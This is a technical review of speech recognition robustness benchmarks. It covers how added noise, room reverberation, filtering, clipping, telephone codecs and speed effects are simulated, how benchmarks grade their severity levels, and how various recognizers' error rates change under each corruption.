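Noise of fixed amplitude is a reasonable model of a cheap microphone, whose hiss doesn't get softer when someone whispers. But the results depend on how loud the original recordings are, so a standard deviation of 0.02 on one dataset is not comparable to 0.02 on another. Normalizing all the speech to the same RMS level before adding the noise would remove this difference.

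Pauses in a recording can make the SNR during speech higher than the label. Shah and colleagues use the add_noise function from the software library torchaudio, which sums the energy of the whole file, including pauses. If the speaker talks for half of the file, the average speech power is half of what it is during the words. The function then adds too little noise, and the SNR during the words is 3 dB higher than the label. If the speaker talks for a quarter of the file, the difference is 6 dB. Two recordings labeled 10 dB can therefore differ by several decibels during the words because one has longer pauses.

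Silence in the noise recording has the opposite effect. If a five-second clip contains half a second of barking and is otherwise silent, its average power is a tenth of the bark's power. At a nominal 10 dB, the bark is therefore as loud as the speech, and the other nine tenths of the recording has no added noise.

*Background noise*, from the benchmark OmniAgentBench, compares released and corrected versions of one clip in several environments, including a coffee shop and a call center. The released versions had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8 dB, and the noise masked the speech. The corrected program measures only the part of the clip that contains speech and targets 15 dB. Its results for five environments range from 14.9 to 16.1 dB. Including pauses in the measurement would have made the released noise too quiet, so the excess noise probably had another cause, such as a lower target.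 Measuring the finished files exposed the problem after the data had been released.

At the lowest severity levels, the noise already present in "clean" speech can be louder than the noise a benchmark adds. If a recording has background hiss 30 dB below the speech, adding noise 40 dB below the speech lowers the true SNR only from 30 to 29.6 dB, so the test is almost identical to the clean one.

### Severity ladders for noise

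*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon et al., 2026) tests whether recognizers have learned the quirks of public test sets, and whether that behavior persists in noisy recordings. Its purpose differs from that of the robustness benchmarks, but its noise levels are comparable to theirs.

| Benchmark or study | Noise | SNR from mildest to most severe level | Levels below 10 dB |
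|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora-2 | Recorded | 20 to −5 dB, six levels | 3 |
| Speech Robust Bench, 2024 version | White, environmental | 10, 5, 1, −10 dB | 3 |
| Speech Robust Bench, 2025 appendix | White, environmental, music, other talkers | 30, 20, 10, 0 dB | 1 |
| Speech Robust Bench, 2025 main text | Environmental | 40, 30, 20, 10 dB | 0 |
| *AVROBUSTBENCH* | Generated and recorded | 40 to 0 dB, five levels | At least 1 |
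| *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* | White | About 40 to 12 dB, six levels | 0 |
| *HuBERT-VIC* | Babble, music, natural | 15, 10, 5, 0 dB | 2 |
| Lebryk and colleagues | White | 20, 10, 5, 0 dB | 2 |

The most severe noise level in one benchmark can be milder than the mildest level in another. The most severe level in the quanvolutional study has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 dB, while the mildest level in the 2024 version of Speech Robust Bench is 10 dB. "Severity 4" on noise therefore has no meaning without the name and version of the benchmark.

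Speech Robust Bench has three different sets of SNR levels, one from 2024 and two in the 2025 paper, though many readers will treat it as a single benchmark. The change between 2024 and 2025 looks deliberate, since Shah and colleagues also changed other parts of the benchmark. The conflict within the 2025 paper is harder to explain, and the online listing for the released data, mshah1's *speech_robust_bench_public*, does not immediately resolve it because it names the subsets without their SNRs.

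The appendix is more likely to be right. It gives a range of 10 to 40 dB only for the adversarial attacks, and someone could easily have copied that range into the main text's description of environmental noise. The predicted sound quality at the hardest level of WHAM! noise is also about as poor as for dinner parties recorded from across the room, which fits 0 dB better than 10. Anyone with the files could check this by subtracting a clean recording from its noisy copy and measuring the remaining noise, if the two are aligned and the mixture wasn't rescaled. Until then, reports of results from the 2025 benchmark should give the appendix's SNR levels and note the conflict.

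### Where recognizers begin to fail

Shah and colleagues publish the increase in WER for each recognizer and type of noise, averaged over the four noise levels. The average doesn't show the level at which a recognizer breaks down, but it does bound the increase at the hardest level. If more noise never lowers the WER, that increase is at least the average and at most four times the average, because the four increases add up to four times the average. The last column below applies these bounds to white noise, with 0 dB as the hardest level. All figures are for LibriSpeech.

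| Recognizer | Clean WER | Average WERD, environmental noise | Average WERD, white noise | Possible WER at 0 dB, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6% | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 3.4–8.8% |
| Canary 1B | 1.7% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.4–12.5% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 7.4–17.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8% | 9.2 | 17.1 | 18.9–70.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | 14.4 | 28.2 | 31.2–115.8% |
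| SpeechT5 | 7.2% | 49.8 | 26.2 | 33.4–112.0% |

(The published heading for the two noise columns reads NWERD, the normalized score. But the same table includes Canary's 205 on accented Spanish, which is a plain WERD, so the heading appears to be a mistake.)

Canary and the self-trained wav2vec model are almost equally accurate on clean speech, but white noise reduces the wav2vec model's accuracy more than six times as much. White noise does more damage than environmental noise to Whisper and both wav2vec models, while environmental noise does more to Parakeet, Canary and especially SpeechT5. No fixed correction, such as "add 9 dB for white noise", would therefore make two noise types equally hard for every recognizer. The noise levels in *StableToken* may be sensible for listeners but still differ in difficulty for the models.

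The same arithmetic limits the loss at 10 dB to twice the average, because the loss at 0 dB is at least as large. For white noise that means at most 3.6 points for Parakeet, 5.4 for Canary and 7.0 for Whisper, and the true values are probably well below those limits. The older wav2vec 2.0 large model must lose more than 5 points at 10 dB. Even if its WER at 0 dB were 100%, the three milder levels would have to account for another 16 points between them, and 10 dB is the harshest of the three.

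Results for newer recognizers are consistent with this. Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open models, including Cohere-Transcribe, Qwen3-ASR and Voxtral, and report that white noise at 10 dB has little effect on overall WER. Strong recognizers thus seem to begin failing in white noise somewhere between 10 and 0 dB. Environmental noise at 10 dB also has little effect on average, though particular sounds may do much more damage.

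*AudioJudge* (2025) offers weaker evidence from a different task, in which GPT-4o-Audio decides which of two spoken answers is better. With white noise at 1 dB, 93% of its verdicts against an answer stayed the same, as did 85% of its verdicts in favor and 73% of its ties. The model evidently still understood much of the speech, but it could choose the better answer from the gist without recognizing every word.

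With competing voices, recognition can start to fail at a higher SNR. On LS-C, the WER was 64.6% with talkative neighbors at a stated 10 dB. That figure comes from an older and weaker model, so it doesn't show where Canary or Qwen3-ASR would fail, but it suggests that SNR levels suited to hiss may be too severe for background speech.

Low error rates on noisy copies of public recordings may also partly reflect familiarity with the recordings. Lebryk and colleagues found that several recognizers reproduce mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. For example, the speaker might say "Thank you, Mr. President" while the reference contains only "Mr. President", and a recognizer that also drops the thanks gets a better score. Several models still did this when the researchers added noise, so a noisy copy of a familiar test set isn't equivalent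 to a new one.

If strong recognizers fail only below 10 dB, most of the newer ladders place most of their levels where noise has little effect. Speech Robust Bench has one level below 10 dB in its appendix ladder and none in its main-text ladder. The 2024 version had three, though the last, −10 dB, would make many human listeners miss words too. The quanvolutional study never goes below 10 dB, but its small emotion and voice-disorder classifiers can fail in milder noise. Their accuracy on neutral speech can fall to about 5.5% under strong white noise, at levels that barely affect current recognizers.

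Averaging over the levels also hides how the loss varies with the amount of noise. Suppose one recognizer loses 0, 0, 1 and 11 points at 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, and another loses 2, 3, 3 and 4. Both have an average WERD of 3 points, but the first suits someone who dictates in a quiet office, and the second suits someone who takes calls beside a busy road. A buyer could see this from the results for each level. Testing in steps of 2 or 3 dB between 10 and 0 dB would show where each recognizer starts to fail much better than another test at 30 or 40 dB would.

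## Reverberation, echo and distance from the microphone

Talking louder can overcome background noise but not reverberation, because reverberation consists of reflections of the speaker's own voice from the walls, floor and ceiling, which get louder as the voice does.

### How a room smears speech

A program adds reverberation by convolving clean speech with a room impulse response (RIR), the room's response to a single click. An RIR begins with a spike for the sound that travels straight to the microphone, followed by a few separate spikes for the first reflections and then a dense tail that fades away. Convolution replaces each speech sample with a copy of the RIR scaled by that sample, then adds up the overlapping copies. If the speech is 4, 2, 0, 0 and the RIR is 1, 0, 0.5, the first four output samples are 4, 2, 2, 1, where the last two are a half-strength copy of the speech in what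 was silence.

Reverberation time, or RT60, is the time sound takes to decay by 60 dB. With an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, sound fades by 10 dB every tenth of a second. In the word *off*, the vowel may be 20 dB stronger than the *f*. If the microphone picks up mostly reflections, the vowel's tail is still about 10 dB stronger than the *f* a tenth of a second after the vowel ends.

Goswami (2026), in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, listened to eight of the reverberant recordings that Whisper small transcribed worst. The errors included confusions between similar consonants, such as *bad* for *bat*, and omitted unstressed words, such as *the* and *to*.

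### Measured and simulated rooms

To measure a room impulse response (RIR), engineers play a known test signal through a loudspeaker, record it in the room and calculate how a click would have sounded. The result captures the room's full effect on sound, but only for one loudspeaker position and one microphone position. For *Predicting word error rate for reverberant speech*, Gamper, Emmanouilidou and colleagues (2019) assembled 15,167 measured RIRs from a dozen public collections and some private ones.

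The image-source method is an alternative that requires less computation and treats each wall as a mirror. Sound that bounces once off a wall arrives as if from a second talker, as far behind the wall as the real talker is in front of it. If a talker and a microphone are 3 meters apart and both are 2 meters from the same wall, the mirror image is 5 meters from the microphone. Its sound arrives about 6 milliseconds after the direct sound, with at most 60% of the direct sound's amplitude. The program repeats this for mirror images of mirror images, which represent sound that bounces more than once.

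Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FFASR* that geometric methods like this one leave out how sound bends around obstacles, scatters off surfaces and resonates at low frequencies. Their benchmark simulates the sound waves themselves up to 2,000 hertz and uses geometry only above that. To check the simulation, they compared it with measured RIRs from one office. Across 15 recognizers, the mean WER was 29.0% with the measured RIRs and 27.7% with the simulated ones, compared with 4.4% for speech recorded without room echo.

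This is good evidence for their simulator, though it comes from only one office and most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, an acoustic simulation company. It doesn't validate the image-source method, which leaves out some of the physics. Saini and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on the more detailed simulations instead of image-source ones cut median WER on measured test data by up to 38%, so those omissions can affect recognition accuracy.

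### Sabine's formula and what it leaves out

Sabine's formula estimates RT60 from the size of a room and its materials:

$$\mathrm{RT60}\approx\frac{0.161\,V}{A},\qquad A=\sum_i S_i\alpha_i.$$

Here $V$ is the volume in cubic meters, $S_i$ is the area of surface $i$ in square meters, and $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of sound energy that surface $i$ absorbs. The sum $A$ is the room's total absorption.

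A room 5 meters long, 4 meters wide and 2.5 meters high has a volume of 50 cubic meters and a surface area of 85 square meters. If every surface absorbs 10% of the sound, $A$ is 8.5 and the RT60 is $0.161\times50/8.5$, or about 0.95 seconds. Covering the 20 square meters of floor with a carpet that absorbs 30% raises $A$ to 12.5 and shortens the RT60 to 0.64 seconds. In the office that Saini and colleagues measured, the RT60 similarly fell from about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls to 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with absorbing panels.

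A single RT60 is a simplification, because materials absorb some frequencies better than others. *dEchorate* (2021), a database of measured RIRs, gives separate values for four frequency bands. Sabine's formula also leaves out the microphone's position, which is a bigger problem for benchmarks. It gives the same RT60 for a phone at the talker's mouth and a smart speaker across the room, although the phone picks up mostly direct sound.

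The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) captures that difference. It is the energy of the direct sound relative to the energy of all the reflections, in decibels. Direct sound loses 6 dB with each doubling of distance, while reflected sound is about equally strong throughout a room. For an ideal room and a talker who radiates sound equally in all directions,

$$\mathrm{DRR}\approx10\log_{10}\frac{A}{16\pi r^2},$$

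where $r$ is the distance in meters. In the uncarpeted room, the DRR is about 12 dB at 10 centimeters, 0 dB at 41 centimeters and −17 dB at 3 meters. The RT60 is 0.95 seconds at all three distances.

Gamper and colleagues tested how well 15 acoustic measures predict WER, using LibriSpeech audiobooks and four recognizers. The best predictors were measures such as clarity (C50), which compares the energy in the first 50 milliseconds of an RIR with the energy after that. These did better than RT60 and the DRR. A straight-line fit to C50 had an average correlation of 0.78 with WER. C50 probably does better than the DRR because the DRR counts very early reflections as interference, although they reinforce a sound instead of covering the next one. The recognizers are old, and reverberation raised their WER from 9–13% to 35–69%, so the exact correlation may not hold for current ones. Still, C50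 looks like a better single measure for setting severity than RT60.

### Varying decay and distance separately

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents WildASR, a benchmark that simulates rooms with the image-source method and varies reverberation time (RT60) and microphone distance in separate series. The first series sets RT60 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. The second keeps RT60 fixed and places the microphone 4, 8 and 16 meters from the speaker.

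The table gives the average increase in error for seven recognizers, pooled over the three levels of each series. The read speech comes from FLEURS and the conversations from MagicData. English scores are WER, and the others are character error rates, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

| Language | Read, clean | Reverberation | Distance | Conversation, clean | Reverberation | Distance |
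|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | +5.3 | +11.7 | 19.9% | +12.0 | +6.1 |
| Chinese | 7.8% | +5.2 | +4.5 | 14.6% | +11.1 | +8.5 |
| Japanese | 5.1% | +10.4 | +8.4 | 19.7% | +25.5 | +13.9 |
| Korean | 5.9% | +9.6 | +13.2 | 19.5% | +27.0 | +20.6 |

In simulated rooms, distance harms recognition of read English twice as much as reverberation on average, mostly because of one recognizer. Deepgram's Nova 2 lost 65.0 points to distance, while the other six lost between 1.9 and 4.7. Without Nova 2, the averages are about 3 points for distance and 2 for reverberation. Two recognizers account for most of the Korean result. Nova 2 and Qwen2-Audio lost about 40 points each, and none of the other five lost more than 5.1.

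Reverberation degrades recognition more for conversational speech than for read speech in all four languages. Distance does too, except in English, where Nova 2 raises the average degradation for read speech. For conversational speech, reverberation does more harm than distance in every language. This doesn't mean decay time matters more than distance in general, because there is no basis for treating an RT60 of 1.6 seconds and a distance of 16 meters as equally severe.

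The two series also overlap, because raising RT60 changes the balance of direct to reflected sound as well as the decay, while increasing the distance changes only the balance. Raising RT60 from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds in a room of fixed size means cutting its absorption to a quarter. By the formula above, that lowers the DRR by 6 dB, as much as doubling the distance.

The distance series also starts too far away for many uses. Direct and reflected sound would be equally strong at 4 meters only in a room with a total absorption of about 800 square meters, nearly a hundred times that of the example room, so reflections dominate at all three distances in almost any real room. A laptop or a phone on a table is usually between half a meter and 2 meters from the person speaking. A level at 1 meter would be more useful than one at 16 meters, which is possible only in a large hall.

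Real distance lowers the SNR and weakens high frequencies as well as changing the DRR, as in *LOTUSDIS* (2025), a collection of Thai meetings recorded on nine microphones at once. People also walk around while they talk. Saini and colleagues simulated this by changing the RIR along the speaker's path, which added 1.3 to 2.7 points to the mean WER.

### The three ladders of Speech Robust Bench

Speech Robust Bench has three corruptions in its "spatial acoustics" category, each with its own measure of severity. The numbers in brackets are Shah and colleagues' estimates of how badly each setting damages the sound, made with software that predicts listeners' ratings. Higher numbers mean worse damage.

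| Corruption | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms | Average RT60 | 0.27 s (51.1) | 0.58 s (64.0) | 0.99 s (69.3) | 1.33 s (68.9) |
| Real rooms | Average SRMR | 9.1 (39.4) | 7.1 (54.6) | 4.1 (69.9) | 1.8 (85.3) |
| Single echo | Delay | 125 ms (54.9) | 250 ms (54.2) | 500 ms (53.6) | 1,000 ms (51.4) |

For simulated rooms, Shah and colleagues calculated the reverberation time (RT60) with Sabine's formula and grouped the room impulse responses (RIRs) by RT60. The benchmark draws a random RIR from the right group for each recording, so two recordings at the same severity level can have very different direct-to-reverberant ratios.

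For real rooms, they used the speech-to-reverberation modulation energy ratio (SRMR). The loudness of speech rises and falls with the syllables, a few times per second. Reverberation fills in the dips and adds faster fluctuations. SRMR is the energy of the slow fluctuations divided by that of the fast ones, so a lower value means more reverberation. *Joint Estimation of Reverberation Time and Direct-to-Reverberation Ratio from Speech* (2015) includes an earlier method that estimates the DRR from SRMR, which suggests that SRMR reflects distance as well as decay.

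Shah and colleagues could have graded the real rooms by RT60 too, as Lebryk and colleagues did when they sorted measured RIRs from the same collection into groups of 0.2 to 0.4, 0.45 to 0.7 and 0.85 to 1.3 seconds. Instead, an SRMR of 4.1 for real rooms and an RT60 of 0.99 seconds for simulated rooms are both "level 3" only because each is third on its list. The estimated damage is almost the same for both at that level, but at level 4 it is much greater for the real rooms. A recognizer may therefore do better on simulated rooms than on real ones at level 4 only because the simulated test is easier.

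The echo severity levels have a more basic flaw, because only the delay changes between them. At every level, the software adds one copy of the speech at about a third of the original amplitude, or roughly 10 dB quieter. A longer delay changes which words the copy overlaps but doesn't make it louder. At 125 milliseconds, the echo of one syllable overlaps the next, while at one second it overlaps much later words and leaves the first second of the recording without an echo.

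A long delay could also cause more insertion errors. If the file includes the end of the echo, the last second contains a faint but clear repetition of the final words, which the recognizer may transcribe. But the estimated damage falls slightly as the delay grows, so calling the longest delay "level 4" is misleading. Keeping the delay fixed and making the echo louder would make each level harder than the one before.

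Averaged over all three corruptions and four severity levels, WER on LibriSpeech rises by 3.0 points for Whisper large-v2, 8.0 for Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B and 9.3 for Canary 1B. These increases are about three times as large as those from environmental noise for Parakeet and Canary, and one and a half times as large for Whisper. Shah and colleagues found Canary especially sensitive to the single echo and to real rooms, and they suspect that Whisper's training data included recordings from more varied acoustic environments.

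### Whisper-RIR-Mega

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) pairs 2,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings with reverberant copies and uses 1,600 of the pairs for testing. Each copy is made with one room impulse response (RIR) and no added noise, so any difference between the two transcripts is due to the room. Goswami groups the RIRs by reverberation time (RT60) or direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR), then samples across the groups so that mildly reverberant rooms don't dominate. The paper describes the RIRs as real, but they come from RIR-Mega, a simulated collection.

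| Whisper model | Reported WER, clean | Reported WER, reverberant | Increase in points | Increase in character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.9% | 70.4% | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| Base | 46.5% | 57.9% | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Small | 35.9% | 43.3% | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 30.1% | 36.0% | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Large-v3 | 29.0% | 31.3% | 2.3 | 1.4 |

These values can't be ordinary word error rates, because Whisper small has a WER of 4.3% on clean LibriSpeech in Speech Robust Bench, not 35.9%. All ten are exact multiples of 1/1,600 before rounding, so they are probably the share of recordings with at least one error. If so, reverberation causes at least one error in an additional 15.5% of recordings for the smallest model and 2.3% for the largest.

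The character error rates don't support Goswami's conclusion that larger models are always more robust. The rate rises by 1.4 points for large-v3 but only 0.5 for medium. Large-v3 makes new mistakes in fewer recordings, yet more of its text is wrong, which could happen if it outputs long passages that nobody spoke in a few recordings.

*RIR-Mega-Speech*, which uses the same two sources, has more plausible figures. On 1,500 pairs, reverberation raised the WER of Whisper small from 5.2% to 7.7%. The WER on reverberant speech was about 6% for RT60s of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% for 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. With a DRR above 10 dB, it was close to the WER on clean speech. WER was highest in rooms with a long RT60 and a low DRR, which is another reason to report both.

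### Reverberation together with noise

Whisper small lost only 2.5 points to reverberation, but rooms usually have background noise as well. Goswami also equalized the loudness of 500 of the reverberant recordings and added white noise at an SNR of 10 to 15 dB. The WER rose by 23 points, from 8.0% to 31.0%.

Noise alone does much less harm. In Speech Robust Bench, white noise worsens Whisper small's score by an average of 5.4 points over the four levels, so the loss at 10 dB is at most twice that, or 10.8 points. The two experiments use different recordings, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Part of the reason may be that the program counts reflections as speech when it sets the SNR, so the direct sound is weaker relative to the noise than the stated SNR.

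Saini and colleagues also found high error rates when echoes and noise were combined. In furnished rooms with one or two sources of noise, their 15 recognizers had a mean WER of 10.1% at an SNR of 14 dB or more, 20.5% at 8 to 12 dB and 41.3% at 6 dB or less. Thirteen of the 15 speakers were not native speakers of English, but WER for the same speakers was 4.4% without room echoes or noise. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time, as ImageNet-C and Speech Robust Bench do, can therefore overestimate how well a recognizer will work in a living room, because it tests noise and echoes separately.

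## Filtering, compression, clipping and special effects

Recorded speech passes through a microphone, often a network, and sometimes an editing program. A small loudspeaker drops the bass, a phone line drops the treble, a microphone set too high cuts off the loudest peaks, and a video editor may speed up the clip.

### Filters and resampling

A low-pass filter removes the frequencies above a cutoff, and a high-pass filter removes those below one, as a tinny earphone does. The cutoff sets the severity of both. Resampling at a lower rate also acts as a low-pass filter.

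Shah and colleagues group these three with gain under "audio processing" and give them the following ladders.

| Corruption | Dial | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Highest frequency kept | 4,000 Hz | 2,833 Hz | 1,666 Hz | 500 Hz |
| High-pass filter | Lowest frequency kept | 500 Hz | 1,333 Hz | 2,166 Hz | 3,000 Hz |
| Resampling | Share of the original rate | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
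| Gain | Multiplier | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The published table prints kHz after every cutoff, which is right only for the first, "4 kHz". The misprint therefore affects more than the 500 Hz low-pass filter. A high-pass filter at 500 kHz would leave silence.

For a file with 16,000 samples per second, the four resampling levels keep frequencies up to 6,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 Hz. Level 2 of resampling therefore keeps the same band as level 1 of the low-pass filter, and the two corruptions test much the same weakness. Even the mildest high-pass filter has a higher cutoff than traditional phone lines, which remove frequencies below about 300 Hz.

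### What a telephone and a 500 Hz filter leave of a word

Telephone sampling keeps frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, and the most severe low-pass filter keeps the lowest eighth of that range. The frequencies in this table are approximate and vary by speaker.

| Part of speech | Where most of its energy lies | After telephone sampling | After the 500 Hz filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the voice | 80–300 Hz | Kept | Kept |
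| Hum of *m* and *n* | Below 500 Hz | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Resonances that identify a vowel | 300–2,500 Hz | Kept | Only the lowest part |
| Burst of *k* | 1,500–4,000 Hz | Mostly kept | Lost |
| Hiss of *sh* | 2,000–6,000 Hz | Partly kept | Lost |
| Burst of *t* | Above 3,000 Hz | Partly kept | Lost |
| Hiss of *s* | Above 4,000 Hz | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Hiss of *f* | Weak, spread up to 8,000 Hz and beyond | Partly kept | Almost all lost |

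On the telephone, *sick* keeps its vowel and its *k* but loses most of the *s*, so it can sound like *thick*. The vowel helps somewhat to tell them apart, because its resonances shift as the tongue moves away from the consonant, and most of that shift is below 4,000 Hz. People therefore follow whole sentences on the phone easily but have trouble with names and codes, which is why they say "S for Sierra".

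After the 500 Hz filter, *sick*, *thick*, *tick* and *ship* sound like nearly the same short hum. The low hum in *b*, *d* and *g* often remains audible, so a listener can tell them from *p*, *t* and *k* but not from each other.

### When gain becomes clipping

Turning up the volume can be undone by turning it down again, as long as every sample stays within the format's range, usually −1 to 1. Multiplying a sample of 0.3 by 10 gives 3, which is outside that range, so the software has to change it to fit.

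Shah and colleagues apply gain with torchaudio's Vol function. In PyTorch's published source code, Vol multiplies every sample by the gain and then clamps the result to the range from −1 to 1. A gain of 10 therefore clips every sample with a magnitude above 0.1, and a gain of 40 clips every sample above 0.025. Unless the benchmark turns the recordings down first, its "gain" is mostly clipping. Clipping flattens the waveform's rounded peaks, and the resulting sharp corners add high frequencies that were not in the original speech.

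The benchmark's own quality estimates also suggest that raising the gain does more than change the volume. Estimated damage rises from 50.8 at the lowest gain to 81.8 at the highest, slightly worse than music as loud as the speech (79.9).

How much of the waveform goes flat depends on how loud the recording was to begin with. Suppose the samples follow a Laplace distribution, a common rough model of speech, with a root-mean-square level of $\sigma$. Then a gain of $g$ flattens a share of

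$$P\left(|x|>\tfrac{1}{g}\right)=e^{-\sqrt{2}/(g\sigma)}.$$

For a recording with $\sigma=0.05$, the four levels clip about 6%, 24%, 39% and 49% of the samples. For a quieter recording with $\sigma=0.02$, the first level clips less than 0.1% and the last 17%. In WildASR, Tay and colleagues avoid this dependence on loudness by setting the threshold separately for each recording so that it always clips the top 40% of amplitude values. They then rescale the result to restore its loudness. Their single setting is about as severe as level 3 of Shah and colleagues' gain for the louder recording.

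Small Whisper models handle the four processing corruptions surprisingly badly. On LibriSpeech, environmental noise raises the WER of Whisper base by 6.6 points and that of wav2vec 2.0 base by 18.9, but audio processing raises them by 63.6 and 30.6. Whisper base starts from a WER of 5.9%, so returning no text would raise it by 94.1 points. If no setting raised it by more than that, an average of 63.6 would require almost complete failure at about 11 of the 16 settings, several of which are mild. More likely, the model adds text that nobody spoke to its transcripts of some harshly filtered or clipped recordings, which can push WER above 100%.

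### Codecs and lost packets

A codec compresses audio for transmission and reconstructs it at the other end. The simplest way to save space is coarse quantization, which rounds each sample to one of a small number of values. The number of bits per sample sets the severity. Eight bits allow 256 values, compared with 65,536 in ordinary 16-bit audio. If the 256 values are evenly spaced, quiet sounds almost disappear, because a sample of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 is only about one step above silence.

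G.711, the standard codec of landlines and many internet calls, spaces its 256 values unevenly. The version that Tay and colleagues use, called µ-law, approximately rounds the sample after this transformation:

$$F(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255|x|)}{\ln 256}.$$

For a sample of 0.01, $F(x)$ is about 0.23, or 29 steps above silence. Loud samples get coarser steps, but their rounding error is small relative to the sound. At 8,000 samples per second, G.711 needs 64,000 bits per second.

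The original GSM codec for mobile phones uses only about 13,000 bits per second. Every 20 milliseconds, it sends the settings of a filter that imitates the mouth and throat, plus a rough outline of the sound that goes into the filter. This works well for one clear voice but less well for other sounds the microphone picks up.

MP3 compression splits a sound into frequency components and rounds them, most coarsely where a louder component nearby will hide the error. The bitrate sets the severity. *AVROBUSTBENCH* similarly uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a sound as a sum of cosine waves, and rounds the size of each wave more coarsely as severity rises. Speech Robust Bench doesn't include a codec, although nearly every voice call goes through one.

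The harm from packet loss depends on how many packets are lost and whether they are adjacent. A packet in an internet call typically holds 20 milliseconds of sound, so losing ten in a row erases a syllable, while ten scattered losses may pass unnoticed. The closest corruption to packet loss in these benchmarks is the random silencing in *AVROBUSTBENCH*.

A gap can also cause errors without removing any words. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between fragments of speech. Their seven recognizers' average WER rose by 2.5 points on read English but by 67.7 points on English conversation. A packet-loss test should therefore count insertions separately from deletions.

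### Telephone codecs and clipping in WildASR

To imitate a phone call, Tay and colleagues resampled each recording to 8,000 samples per second, applied the G.711 or GSM codec, and resampled it to 16,000. The table gives the average increase in error for the seven recognizers, measured by word error rate for English and character error rate for the other languages.

| Language | Type of speech | Clean | G.711 | GSM | Clipping |
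|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Read | 4.1% | +6.3 | +1.1 | +11.5 |
| English | Conversation | 19.9% | +0.6 | +3.0 | +10.7 |
| Chinese | Read | 7.8% | +0.8 | +1.6 | +10.1 |
| Chinese | Conversation | 14.6% | +2.3 | +10.4 | +22.7 |
| Japanese | Read | 5.1% | +1.6 | +5.4 | +8.5 |
| Japanese | Conversation | 19.7% | +9.4 | +14.1 | +32.3 |
| Korean | Read | 5.9% | +2.9 | +2.0 | +12.5 |
| Korean | Conversation | 19.5% | +5.3 | +28.0 | +27.0 |

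Clipping does the most harm in every row except Korean conversation, where GSM is slightly worse. But clipping is tested at only one, severe strength, so these results don't show that it is a bigger problem than phone codecs in everyday use.

Two of the English averages are misleading because each includes one outlier. G.711 raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate on read English by 42.5 points, but none of the other six recognizers had an increase of more than 0.6. Without Qwen2-Audio, the average increase is 0.3 points. Clipping raised Nova 2's error rate by 54.4 points and the others' by 2.0 to 6.8, and the average increase without Nova 2 is 4.4.

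Missing high frequencies can't explain Qwen2-Audio's failure, because GSM has the same 4,000 Hz limit and made its results only 3.0 points worse. G.711 also didn't reduce its accuracy on read Chinese. Tay and colleagues' examples of phone-codec failures include a transcript that breaks off after a few words and then repeats a marker for a sigh. A few such transcripts can raise the average error a lot, so it would help to report the median across recordings too.

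For the other recognizers, a clean telephone line barely raises error rates on read English. Conversation over GSM is much harder outside English, where error rates rise by 10.4 to 28.0 points. Human transcribers averaged a 4.7% error rate on samples from across WildASR, so most of the material is intelligible, but Tay and colleagues don't give a separate figure for clipped or compressed speech.

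### Speed, tempo and pitch

Changing the *speed* of a recording alters its length and pitch, while changing the *tempo* alters only its length. A speed change turns the original sound $x(t)$ into $x(\alpha t)$, which divides its length by $\alpha$ and multiplies every frequency by $\alpha$. To change the tempo, the software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces (30 milliseconds long in Speech Robust Bench), moves them closer together or farther apart, and blends the edges.

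PyTorch's pitch-shift function first stretches the recording without changing its pitch, then resamples it to the original length, which shifts all the frequencies.

| Change | A 10-second recording becomes | A voice at 200 Hz becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double speed | 5 seconds | 400 Hz |
| Double tempo | 5 seconds | 200 Hz |
| Pitch up one octave | 10 seconds | 400 Hz |

People often confuse "speed" and "tempo". For example, a PyTorch tutorial sets a tempo filter to 0.8 with the comment "reduce the speed". Anyone comparing two benchmarks should check which operation the code performs.

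Speech Robust Bench classifies all of these changes as special effects. It has 11 special effects, and the first three rows below each cover two of them.

| Effect | Dial | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster speed, faster tempo | Factor | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Slower speed, slower tempo | Factor | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Pitch up, pitch down | Octaves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
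| Bass boost | Decibels | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Treble boost | Decibels | 10 | 23 | 36 | 50 |
| Chorus | Delay in milliseconds | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Phaser | Strength of the delayed sound | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Tremolo | Depth | 50% | 66% | 83% | 100% |

These effects degrade Canary's accuracy much more than Whisper's. Averaged over all 11 effects and four levels, WER on LibriSpeech rises by 12.7 points for Canary and 1.6 for Whisper large-v2. On TED talks, the increases are 10.6 and 2.3 points. Canary is more accurate than Whisper on clean LibriSpeech, but its average WER under effects is 14.4%, against 5.5% for Whisper. Shah and colleagues found Canary much more sensitive than Whisper to changes in speed and pitch.

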